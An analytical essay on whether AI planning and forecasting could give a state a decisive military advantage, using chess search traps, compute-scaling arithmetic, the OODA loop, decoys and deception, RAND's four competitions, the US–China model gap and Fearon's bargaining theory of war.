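1. The defender sends the convoy with most of its escorts.
2. The rival lets the ships into the island's harbour, then sinks an old freighter across the entrance.
3. The defender either keeps the escorts inside or clears a narrow passage and sends them out one at a time.
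4. If the escorts stay, the rival lands troops at the mainland port they used to protect. If they leave, submarines waiting outside sink them.

A planner who looks three decisions ahead sees 4,000 tonnes of supplies ashore and every escort afloat, and recommends the convoy, but one who looks four ahead recommends the small boats. The tree has to include only one of the rival's replies at step 2, because the rival needs only one good reply. At step 3 it has to include every answer open to the defender, because the rival's trap fails if even one of them is good.

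In their research on chess programs, *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) call a position a level-k trap if the opponent can force a win within k moves, counting both sides' moves. The blocked harbour is a level-3 trap. To avoid it, the planner must search four moves ahead, because the mistake that leads into the trap also counts as a move.

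The researchers took 200 games between grandmasters and checked the position after 47 moves, again counting both sides' moves. In about 12 per cent of these positions, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or lower. Milder traps, in which a player loses a serious advantage but not the game, are more common. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) found at least one in 52 per cent of 50 grandmaster games.

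The researchers expected shallow traps to be very rare in Go, where a player wins by surrounding more territory than the opponent. A single move seldom ends a game of Go that would otherwise last dozens more, whereas a chess player who loses the king loses the game. They argued this from the rules and did not count traps in Go as they did in chess. The contrast is still useful for thinking about war, because an operation that depends on one port, bridge or headquarters is more like chess, and a long war of attrition is more like Go.

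Some campaigns have been decided by something close to a trap. In May 1940 the best French and British divisions advanced into Belgium to meet what they took to be the main German attack. German armour crossed the river Meuse south of them and reached the Channel a week later, cutting them off. France signed an armistice about six weeks after the attack began, although the Allies had at least as many tanks as Germany.

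### What more computing buys

Looking further ahead quickly becomes expensive. If each decision offers b serious options, there are b² sequences of two decisions and b³ sequences of three, so examining every sequence of d decisions costs about b^d. A planner with k times the computing can add x decisions, where b^x = k, which gives:

x = log k / log b

| Computing, compared with the rival's | Extra decisions if b = 3 | Extra decisions if b = 10 | Extra decisions if b = 30 |
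|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 100 times | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

If each decision has ten options, a planner with ten times the computing power can look one decision further ahead. That decision may be the rival's, in which case the planner learns what the rival could do but not how to respond.

In the 2012 chess experiments, programs that looked two, four and six moves ahead examined about 1,000, 10,000 and 200,000 positions respectively. The number grew by a factor of about 3.8 per move, much less than the thirty or so legal moves in a typical position, because search programs can skip branches that cannot change the answer. Yet the program that looked six moves ahead took only 66 per cent of the points against the one that looked two ahead, despite examining 200 times as many positions. Both programs judged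 unfinished games by playing them out at random, so they used little knowledge of chess.

Most leads in planning depth are therefore worth little. If one staff looks six decisions ahead and the other looks seven, both will choose the same plan unless the seventh decision reveals something new. If it reveals a trap, the lead may decide the campaign. Pruet and colleagues expect a side's options to increase in jumps, as its planning passes the depths at which traps typically lie. But nobody knows what those depths are in military operations. The two works the paper cites on this point are about language models solving problems and how people reason in games, and neither has data on traps in war.

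Setting a trap also takes more depth than avoiding one. Once the convoy is in the harbour, the rival can find the winning sequence by looking three decisions ahead. The defender has to look four ahead to stay out. To plan the trap from the start, the rival has to look five ahead, because the sequence then includes its own preparatory move and the defender's mistake. With ten options per decision, that means examining 100,000 sequences, a hundred times as many as a defender who looks three ahead and sails in. A small lead in depth therefore mostly protects a side from blunders, while deliberately trapping an opponent requires a larger lead.

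A side may still lay traps that it isn't sure will work, because it often loses little when one fails. If it gains G when a trap works and loses C when the rival avoids it, the trap is worth laying when its chance of success exceeds C/(G + C). If the gain is ten times the loss, any chance better than one in eleven is enough. Pruet and his co-authors expect AI to make such traps easier to produce, and a side has a reason to try them if it believes its rival is short-sighted, even if that belief is wrong.

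The formula suggests that large leads will come more from better judgement than from extra hardware. A planner that can examine a million sequences can look six decisions ahead if each decision has ten serious options. If its software can narrow these to five, the same computing power reaches 8.6 decisions ahead. Getting that far with ten options would take nearly 400 times as much computing power. But the software has to discard the right five, and in 1973 Israel's analysts had in effect discarded the option Egypt chose.

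A poor method can waste all the extra computing. The 2010 chess study tested UCT, a program that samples many lines of play, concentrates on the promising ones and averages the results. It recognised level-3 traps but scored level-5 traps almost as highly as the best moves, even with ten times the effort a systematic search needed to find them. It spent nearly 70 per cent of its time on positions beyond the depth of the trap. Later programs such as AlphaZero combined this kind of sampling with trained neural networks and played chess better than any human, so the weakness is not inherent in sampling. But a staff that ranks plans by their average result over thousands of simulated wars could make the same mistake, because a single devastating reply hardly changes the average if the simulated enemy seldom chooses it.

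### Computing as a national resource

If planning depth depends on computing power, governments will want to know how much their rivals have. Pruet and colleagues propose two measures. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce output from AI models of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use the country's computing power for a national purpose and when it becomes available. Suppose one country has ten times as many AI chips as another but needs a month to take them from commercial users, while the other needs a day. In a three-week crisis, the country with fewer chips could have more computing power for its planners.

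They do not compare countries by either measure, but they estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They add that output on this scale has not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models aren't capable enough or because nobody has found the right way to use them. For planning, another possible reason is the amount of computing needed to look each further step ahead. A headquarters that can already look six decisions ahead with one data centre gains little from borrowing nine more of the same size.

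### Hidden information and missing ships

Commanders, unlike chess players, have to plan without seeing their opponent's whole position. A program that ranked 33rd in the world at competitive Pokémon battles faced the same difficulty, because each player hides part of their team and chance affects the results. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) explains that for each further turn it looked ahead, the program had to make assumptions about the opponent's choice, what the opponent was hiding and the outcome of chance events. Beyond a certain point, looking further ahead made its decisions worse. Not looking ahead at all was no better, so its developers had to find the right number of turns.

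The further ahead a plan looks, the less likely its forecast is to be right throughout. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a six-step forecast has a 26 per cent chance of being entirely right, and a seventh step reduces this to 21 per cent. Ten times as much computing power may make a seventh step possible, but it doesn't make the first six more accurate, whereas better intelligence can. If each step were 90 per cent reliable, the six-step forecast would have a 53 per cent chance of being entirely right.

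Planning for every listed reply, not just the most likely one, avoids part of this problem, but the plan will still fail if the harbour is shallower than the chart shows.

Researchers have known since the 1980s that deeper search can produce worse decisions even when nothing is hidden, an effect called lookahead pathology. It is strongest where there are many options, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and the program scores positions crudely. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) proved that it can also affect UCT, but the theorem covers only a version of UCT that explores almost indiscriminately. For a search of 1,000 positions, the theorem requires an exploration constant above 8,000, whereas the earlier chess experiments used 0.4. The paper's experiments found the effect in a wider range of artificial games, but earlier work had found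 it uncommon in real ones.

Planning further ahead usually does no harm, but its value depends on the problem. In a supply schedule, a ship that arrives an hour late changes little, so it makes sense to plan many steps ahead. In a standoff at sea, one captain's decision to fire can change everything that follows, so a detailed plan for the week after is mostly guesswork.

A plan also needs forces to carry it out. The rival cannot spring the harbour trap without submarines, however early its software finds the opportunity, and foresight cannot make the island's runway handle eight landings a day. Germany defeated France in 1940 but later lost to a coalition that produced far more ships, aircraft and tanks. If "decisive" means settling the whole conflict, a series of brilliant campaigns may not be enough against a rival that can replace its losses. Superior planning is more likely to be decisive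 in a short war over a single objective, where the loser has no time to recover.

### Acting faster

A side that moves twice while its rival moves once doesn't need to set deep traps. A chess player allowed two moves in a row would usually win very quickly. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, built a theory of war on this kind of advantage. He described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting, now known as the OODA loop. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of his briefing slides, he advises commanders to work at a faster tempo than the enemy or, better, to get inside the enemy's cycle.

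Boyd began with air combat, where he wanted a fighter that could lose and regain speed quickly while turning more tightly than its opponent, so that an attacker would overshoot. He then applied the idea to whole armies, arguing that an enemy who keeps responding to a situation that has already changed becomes confused, overreacting to some threats and underreacting to others. Germany's 1940 campaign was one of his examples. If AI speeds up a staff's planning as much as it did in the US Air Force's experiments, Boyd's theory implies a large advantage.

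The advantage is smaller when measured over the whole cycle of planning and acting. Suppose a staff takes six hours to plan a convoy's next move, and the ships take ten hours to carry it out. Software that plans in ten minutes is 36 times as fast as the staff, but it shortens the whole cycle only from 16 hours to a little over ten, making the cycle about 1.6 times as fast. Faster planning therefore matters more in cyber operations and air defence, where action takes seconds, than in operations where soldiers have to load ships.

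Speed also helps only if the decision is sound. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) treats each decision as a hypothesis that action tests, and warns that faster processing may simply hasten a bad decision if the information is poor or the interpretation is flawed. Grant Hammond, an admirer of Boyd who edited his slides, likewise writes that rapidity includes knowing when to slow down.

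*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) cites critics who think the theory has little to offer on problems beyond tactics, such as managing nuclear brinkmanship. The article itself argues that orientation matters more than speed, and that machines cannot reliably supply it because they learn from past data while war keeps producing new situations. Language models have since weakened that objection, but it still holds where facts are scarce. A government deciding whether its rival would fight over the island may gain more from waiting a day for the rival's answer than from making twenty decisions in the meantime.

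### Considering more options

AI can also give a staff more plans to choose from. Finding one good option that the rival has never considered can be worth more than looking several decisions further ahead, because a rival that has left a move off its list won't find it however far ahead it looks. But considering more options leaves less computing for looking ahead. With a hundred options at each point instead of ten, a staff can look only half as far ahead with the same computing.

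More options also bring diminishing returns. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, the best of 100 2.5 better and the best of 1,000 3.2 better. The staff gets this full benefit only if it can recognise the best plan. If the errors in the software's scoring are as large as the real differences between plans, the highest-scoring plan delivers only about 70 per cent of the expected improvement, and it will look better than it is because scoring errors helped it rank first.

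### Would a short lead in general AI be enough?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious argument about it in 2024, in the section of *Situational Awareness* titled "The Free World Must Prevail". He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. The two sides had roughly similar numbers of troops and tanks, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology.

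He argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a lead might grow. The first group to automate AI research would improve its AI faster, use the better AI to speed up further improvement, and eventually turn its lead into an economic, industrial and military advantage.

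Some writers think a lead of a few months would be decisive. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has China only a few months behind as superintelligence approaches, and concludes that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage. How much a lead matters depends on how long the period of rapid AI progress lasts. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, points out that if it lasts a year or two, developers who start it a year or two behind will have barely begun when the leaders finish.

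At ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of ordinary progress, far less than the gap in the Gulf War. For three months to equal 25 years, progress would have to be a hundred times as fast as normal. Otherwise, the lead would be decisive only if it took the leader past some threshold that gave a sudden, large advantage. Aschenbrenner suggests hacking that could shut down a rival's forces. Pruet and colleagues treat gradual and abrupt improvement as two limiting cases and do not claim to know which is right. They also describe an intermediate case, in which AI becomes extraordinary in a few fields, such as hacking, but remains ordinary in others.

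None of these arguments depends much on planning. In Aschenbrenner's account, the advantage comes from inventing weapons and building them in robotic factories. Even if he is right, it does not follow that a headquarters with better planning software can win a war with the weapons it has. A lead in knowledge also takes time to become a lead in equipment. By 1991 the coalition had already built its stealth aircraft and guided bombs and trained crews to use them. A country with a one-year lead in AI would have to design, test and manufacture its new weapons before its rival caught up. The rival might do so by stealing the models, which Aschenbrenner thought China could do unless American companies greatly improved their security.

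Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which leaves the rival's nuclear deterrent in place, from a "strategic monopoly", in which that deterrent would no longer constrain the leading state. Aschenbrenner expects a side with superintelligence to be able to find its rival's submarines, sabotage its launchers and intercept any missiles that remained. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel as a recent example of superior technology, because defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 missiles and drones. At that rate, about three missiles would get through in a nuclear attack of the same size.

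## Do the gains cancel out when both sides have AI?

The value of a better planning tool depends on what the other side has. Most arguments for a decisive edge are based on only one side improving, but between the United States and China that would not last long. RAND (2026) reports that the Chinese military treats AI as central to what it calls "intelligentization", which is a top priority for Xi Jinping and part of the military's effort to match or surpass the American armed forces by mid-century.

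### What chess ratings suggest

The simplest case is a pure contest, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Chess is such a contest, and its rating system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of about 0.64. If both players improve by 300 points, the lead and the expected score stay the same. If only the stronger player improves, the lead grows to 400 points and the expected score rises to 0.91. If only the weaker player improves, the formerly stronger player trails by 200 points and has an expected score of 0.24.

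If military staffs were like chess players, equal improvements would cancel out, but a side that stopped improving would fall behind. The Elo formula for predicting chess results assumes that only the gap in skill matters, but the level of play has some effect even in chess. The better both players are, the more often they draw, so organisers of computer tournaments make the programs start from unbalanced positions to get enough decisive games.

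### Where the analogy fails

Chess gives both players the same pieces, whereas a war usually starts with unequal forces, different geography and different aims. Equal improvement can then change who wins, because skill brings out any advantage built into the contest. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid to make a line of four, either of two beginners may win, but the player who moves first always wins if both play perfectly. In draughts, perfect play by both sides produces a draw.

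Nobody has worked out which side a blockade would favour if both sides planned perfectly. If it would favour the blockading rival, the island's owner would be worse off when both sides have excellent staffs than when both have mediocre ones. If it would favour the owner, who has to run supplies through, equal progress would hurt the rival instead.

Better planning on both sides also tends to favour the side with more forces. In chess, a beginner with an extra rook can easily lose to another beginner, but a grandmaster with an extra rook will almost always beat another grandmaster. A weaker navy's best hope is often that the stronger one will blunder, and good planning software on both sides makes blunders rarer.

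Equal gains can also change the outcome of a war by shortening its battles. Under Lanchester's equations for the losses of two armies, if AI triples the rate at which each side puts opponents out of action, the battle takes a third of the time. The same side still wins with the same number of survivors, because the ratio of the two rates is unchanged. But if the island's defenders could have held out for a month, they now have ten days, and allies who need three weeks to arrive would come too late to save the island.

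### Choices that no forecaster can predict

Some gains in forecasting cancel out even if only one side has the software. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The guesser wins if the coins match, and the hider wins if they differ. If the hider chooses at random but shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a guesser who knows this can win 60 per cent of games by always showing heads, and no forecaster can do better. If the hider shows heads half the time, the guesser wins half the games on average whichever side they show, so more data or computing doesn't help.

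The convoy's choice between a northern and a southern approach is a similar game with unequal stakes. Suppose the rival can watch only one approach. It would sink ten ships if it caught the convoy in the north but only five in the south, where the defender's aircraft can help. A convoy that always goes south will lose five ships once the rival notices the habit. If the convoy instead goes north at random one time in three, the rival can expect to sink about 3.3 ships whether it watches the north (10 × 1/3) or the south (5 × 2/3), so it gains nothing from knowing the probabilities.

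This defence takes almost no effort, and a side without any AI can use it by rolling dice. But it only stops an opponent from predicting the choice. The opponent can still discover it afterwards, from a satellite that sees which way the ships are heading or a spy who reads the sailing order. The defence also works only where several options are reasonably good, so a government can't sensibly use it to decide whether to mobilise its reserves.

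A staff that always accepts its software's top recommendation gives up this protection. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that the Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which also release models to the public. A rival could describe the convoy's situation to a similar model and see what it recommends. Without the defender's secret data, the rival might not get the same answer, but it could get a good idea of which options the defender's software would list.

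The rival can also make the defender predictable by removing options. The National Defense University's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering* argues that advantage increasingly comes from channelling an opponent's behaviour "toward predictable pathways" and preventing it from adapting. If the rival mines the northern approach, the convoy has to go south, and choosing a route at random no longer helps. This is a sound objection to relying on randomness, but a weaker argument that the advantage comes from AI, because laying the mines takes ships and the defender's software can look for ways to keep both routes open.

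### Deception and corrupted data

The defender can also corrupt the evidence its rival's forecasts depend on. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that technologies of misdirection now appear to be winning, contrary to the long-standing American hope that AI would show commanders everything on the battlefield. Their full essay in War on the Rocks proposes that AI could produce "fog of war machines", automated planners that work out how to confuse an enemy. They expect sensors to feed military AI enormous amounts of mostly irrelevant, noisy or false data, while real signs of a hidden target remain rare and ambiguous.

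A defender might cancel out a rival's better software by adding decoys. Suppose the rival's software is tracking 100 contacts at sea, of which ten are supply boats and 90 are cheap decoys. It recognises nine of the ten boats and mistakes one decoy in ten for a boat, so it flags 18 contacts, half of them real. If better software halves its error rate on decoys, two-thirds of the flagged contacts will be real. But the defender can then double the number of decoys, and the proportion falls back to half. The improvement therefore helps the rival only if it costs less than the extra decoys.

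The defender can also use AI to improve the decoys. If it has recognition software similar to the rival's, it can test each design against that software before sending any decoys to sea. The rival can also train its software on imitation decoys, so neither side has an obvious lasting advantage.

False data can do more harm than missing data. Suppose the rival's sensors correctly report the convoy's route 90 per cent of the time, and the defender then learns to fake the signs. A rival that knew the reports were usually wrong could do the opposite of what they suggested, so the most the defender can achieve against a suspicious rival is to make the reports right half the time, which makes them useless. But if the rival still trusts its sensors, the defender can send the rival's whole coastguard to the wrong side of the island. A side that has excellent software but wrongly trusts its data may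 therefore do worse than a side that has no software and knows it is guessing.

The problem can arise even without an ingenious enemy. The Atlantic Council warns that flooding decision-support systems with noisy data can add to the fog of war for commanders if the systems lack quality safeguards. Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that American officials are also worried, because they think the information environment is already much less transparent than it was and that AI will make it worse.

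### RAND's four competitions

In the RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to war more broadly. They examined quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they start from a world in which AI has removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. That assumption is generous to the technology, so the limits they still find are more interesting.

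The researchers use Lanchester's square law to weigh quantity against quality. In their example, 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as effective as an opposing drone, face 950 drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. The ninefold figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D. They think this is about the largest lead in quality anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent, and a threefold advantage in numbers is enough to match it.

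They expect AI to make such numbers affordable. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit or ejection seat, and its owner can store it for years like a missile instead of paying to train a pilot. They estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. For the same money, a country could buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, which under the square law would offset each one being about 22 times less effective.

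The square law exaggerates this advantage if the drones cannot all reach the fight at once. They also need runways, fuel and weapons, which don't become 4.7 times cheaper when the aircraft do. But if the argument is even roughly right, equal access to AI would shift the balance of power towards the country that can build more aircraft and is willing to lose them, and for decades the Pentagon has preferred to buy fewer, better aircraft.

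In the contest between hiding and finding, the researchers expect the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken. They imagine AI coordinating swarms of decoys, faking radio traffic and moving troops when no satellite is overhead. They also point out that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. That shouldn't carry much weight by itself. Airline scheduling is NP-hard too, and airlines produce good schedules every day because they rarely need the perfect one. NP-hardness matters more in war, where a clever enemy can deliberately create the difficult cases. The researchers argue more convincingly that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

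The agreement with Geist and Blumenthal is not independent support, because Geist is one of the seven authors of the RAND study.

The researchers expect armed forces to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to reach them, rather than use AI to let a single headquarters direct everything or every drone decide for itself. A captain near the island can see that a coastguard ship has turned its guns towards him, while headquarters knows that the two governments are an hour from an agreement. AI that improves their reasoning does not give either one the other's information. This argument is strongest when the enemy is jamming communications. With a fast and secure link, headquarters could see what the captain sees, and there would be less reason to leave the decision to him.

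Cyber operations are the only area where the study gives an optimistic outlook for defence. Today, an attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect all of it. AI that writes better code could remove many flaws before anyone installs the software. But armed forces keep old software for a long time, so attackers may benefit from AI before defenders do. AI systems also become targets, and an enemy who takes over the one guarding a network effectively controls that network.

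Burdette and his co-authors conclude that the United States should look for ways to use AI that rely on mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. They call their assessment preliminary, and it rests on arguments and simple models rather than trials. They do not expect a better algorithm alone to win any of the four competitions, and they think the advantage may go to whichever side reorganises best.

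### Cheap prediction makes data and judgement more valuable

Economists call two goods complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. If printers become cheaper, people buy more of them and need more ink. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) apply this idea to war in *Prediction and Judgment*. They divide a decision into four parts, which a Georgia Tech summary lists as data about the situation, prediction from those data, judgement about how to act in line with one's goals and values, and action. Because machine learning has made prediction easier, they expect its complements, data and judgement, to become more valuable.

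They also expect rivals to attack whatever has become valuable. If software can work out with little effort when the island's garrison will run short of shells, the ledger that records the shells is worth stealing, and the garrison has a reason to keep a false one. Rivals can also attack judgement, though this is harder. The defender's government has to decide how many lives it will risk to get a convoy through. The rival could make that decision harder by placing fishing boats with families aboard among its coastguard ships, in the hope that ministers will disagree and delay the convoy.

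In the rest of their forecast, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they expect uncertainty, organisational friction and constant controversy rather than rapid robotic wars and decisive shifts in power. They also expect new demands for data and judgement to make armed forces more complex. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) cautions that the conditions behind AI's commercial success, such as the availability of data, may not hold in war.

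Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before ChatGPT, when military AI mostly meant statistical prediction. Language models can now also be used to propose goals, question assumptions and weigh outcomes against each other, all of which look more like judgement. In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), M.L.R. Smith argues that sophisticated analysis may no longer set experts apart from anyone else with a good AI system, and that judgement would then matter more. He leaves open whether AI might eventually exercise that judgement itself.

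If AI becomes good at judgement, both sides will have plenty of advice about it, but their data and values would still differ. An AI system might estimate that pushing through a blockade would save the island but lose 200 lives, but it could not learn from more data whether the island is worth those lives. Two governments with the same estimate could reasonably choose differently, and the one willing to accept greater losses may get its way. The case that judgement will still matter is therefore stronger if it rests on differing values than if it rests on machines being bad at judgement.

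### What keeps the gains unequal

How far the gains cancel out also depends on how quickly a rival can get similar tools. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) lists talent, data, computing power and effective governance among the factors that determine a country's military competitiveness in AI, and some of these spread much faster than others.

The models themselves spread quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every leading model came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. It also found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A country with no AI industry of its own can therefore use something close to the previous generation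 of models if it has the chips to run them.

The gap between the best American and Chinese AI models seemed to be closing in the spring of 2026. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent. Elbaum notes that this figure comes from the Arena leaderboard, and that the gap had been 17 per cent in 2023. By December, however, no Chinese model was among the top ten in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Qi (祁, 2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American large models taken the lead again?"). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

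Part of that change came from the test, which Artificial Analysis revised in late October to add real software engineering, scientific research and harder reasoning. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version. Qi thinks the new test may reveal a difference that the old ones missed. That seems plausible, and it matters here because planning a campaign is more like a long research task than answering a question in a chat. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

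Chinese companies have kept up partly through distillation, in which developers train a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Elbaum explains that this works even if the teacher's owner keeps its inner workings secret, because developers need only its answers. He cites Stanford researchers who produced a capable model for $600 in 2023, whereas training Meta's Llama had cost $82,000. The comparison understates the cost of distillation, because the Stanford team started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained. But he is right that the chip export controls the United States introduced in 2022 cannot stop a rival from learning from published answers.

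American companies are now trying to restrict this kind of copying. Qi expects Chinese developers to have to rely more on their own computing power, data and methods. Qi also suggests that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, may be another reason for the American lead. If so, a lead in models could become harder to close than it has been.

More computing power helps less with planning than with building models, because planning each further step ahead takes so much of it. But it lets a staff run more agents, test more decoys and examine more of the intelligence it collects. The United States also has an advantage in money, with $285.9 billion of private investment in AI, according to the Stanford figures.

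Secret data spreads slowest. A model trained on another model's answers can learn to write a convincing supply plan, but it won't learn how many missiles the defender has left or which crane is broken. Each side therefore plans best for its own forces. Experience of war is also private data. American staffs gained some in Iran that Chinese staffs cannot copy from a public model, though it loses value as enemies change their methods.

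Organisation can outweigh a lead in models. Suppose one country has models seven months ahead of its rival's but takes two years to get each into its headquarters, while the rival takes one year. The rival's officers will be working with models five months more advanced. Elbaum accepts that access to the best models is necessary but not sufficient, since the armed forces also have to integrate, test and deploy them. For much staff work, the best models aren't even necessary, because last year's can summarise a report or draft a sailing schedule perfectly well. The foreword to Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, from the US Army War College, likewise says the advantage lies in systems that expose uncertainty, encourage critical questions and adapt better than the adversary. Danzig similarly emphasises assimilation by staffs.

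Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers inside AI companies and to get exclusive use of important new abilities before their public release. This would lengthen the American lead in access by a few months. Those months would be useful to a command that can switch models in a week, but if testing takes a year, a rival would have copied the new model before it entered service.

### When gains cancel, persist or leave both sides worse off

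Gains should come closest to cancelling when rivals get similar tools at about the same time and use them in contests where neither has a built-in advantage. One example would be two matched fleets contesting a long series of convoys and patrols, since each side could learn from the last voyage and adjust. Gains should persist when they depend on something the rival can neither copy nor easily counter, such as secret data, larger factories or a staff that adopts new models quickly. A temporary lead may also be enough if the leader can use it before the rival catches up. A seven-month lead would outlast many wars, but it is short compared with decades of strategic competition.

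Rivals can also end up worse off than if neither had adopted AI. Suppose two equally good staffs are competing for something worth 100 to each, and that a planning system costs 20 and is worth 300 rating points. If only one side buys the system, its expected share rises from 50 to about 85, which leaves it 65 after paying. This gives the following results for one side, and the other side's are the same in reverse:

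| | Rival does not buy | Rival buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Buy** | 65 | 30 |
| **Do not buy** | 50 | 15 |

Buying is the better choice whatever the rival does, yet when both buy, each ends up with 30 instead of 50. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it happens at any cost up to 35. The true cost may be higher than the price of the software, because each side also has to pay for decoys, protect its data and check that nobody has tampered with its models.

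The result changes if the tools have benefits that don't come at the rival's expense. If each system also saves its owner 25 in fuel and staff time, both sides end up with 55 and are better off than before. Much of what AI does for a headquarters today has benefits of this kind. For example, a navy that unloads its ships faster keeps that benefit even if its rival learns to do the same. Avoiding a war that neither side wants would be a much larger shared gain.

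## Does AI foresight make a crisis safer or more dangerous?

Two governments that go to war would usually have been better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. Whether AI can help them reach such an agreement depends on what prevents it. If one government has misjudged its chances of winning, a better forecast should help. If neither trusts the other to keep an agreement, or each fears being attacked first, accurate forecasts may make no difference or may make matters worse.

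### How better forecasts could make room for a settlement

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagined two people who have to divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each of them more than $30 is therefore better for both than fighting. The set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting is called the bargaining range. The same reasoning applies to states, so Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

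The two governments may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose control of the island and its waters is worth 100 to each government, a war would do 10 worth of damage to each, and they can divide the prize by sharing patrols, fishing and gas revenue. The rival rates its chance of winning at 0.7, so it expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war and demands at least that much. The island's owner rates the rival's chance at only 0.4, so it expects to keep 60 − 10 = 50 by fighting and will concede at most 50, which means no settlement can satisfy both.

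Now suppose better forecasts bring the two estimates of the rival's chances closer together, so that the rival puts them at 0.55 and the owner puts them at 0.5. The rival will accept as little as 45 and the owner will concede up to 60, so both prefer any settlement between those figures to war.

For keeping the peace, agreement between the two staffs' forecasts matters more than accuracy. If both governments wrongly put the rival's chance of winning at 0.9, they could still agree to give it something between 80 and 100. The forecasts don't have to match exactly, either. Some settlement exists as long as the rival's estimate of its own chances exceeds the owner's estimate of them by less than the combined cost of the war, which is 20 points here.

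Whether AI would produce agreement depends on why the estimates differ. Fearon gives three reasons. Leaders may be emotionally attached to the idea that their soldiers are braver. War is complicated enough that competent analysts can reach different conclusions from the same facts. Each side also knows things that the other does not. Software should help most with complexity, since two staffs that simulate the same campaign thousands of times with similar models will probably disagree less than two staffs relying on intuition. It can do little about secrets, because each side's software lacks the information the other side is hiding.

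### Secrets and bluffs

Governments could in principle clear up their disagreements by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and resolve in order to get a better deal. The other side knows this and discounts what it hears. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was bound to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

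Governments also hide strengths. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia refused the compromises that Japan offered throughout 1903. Fearon points out that Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by explaining how it planned to win.

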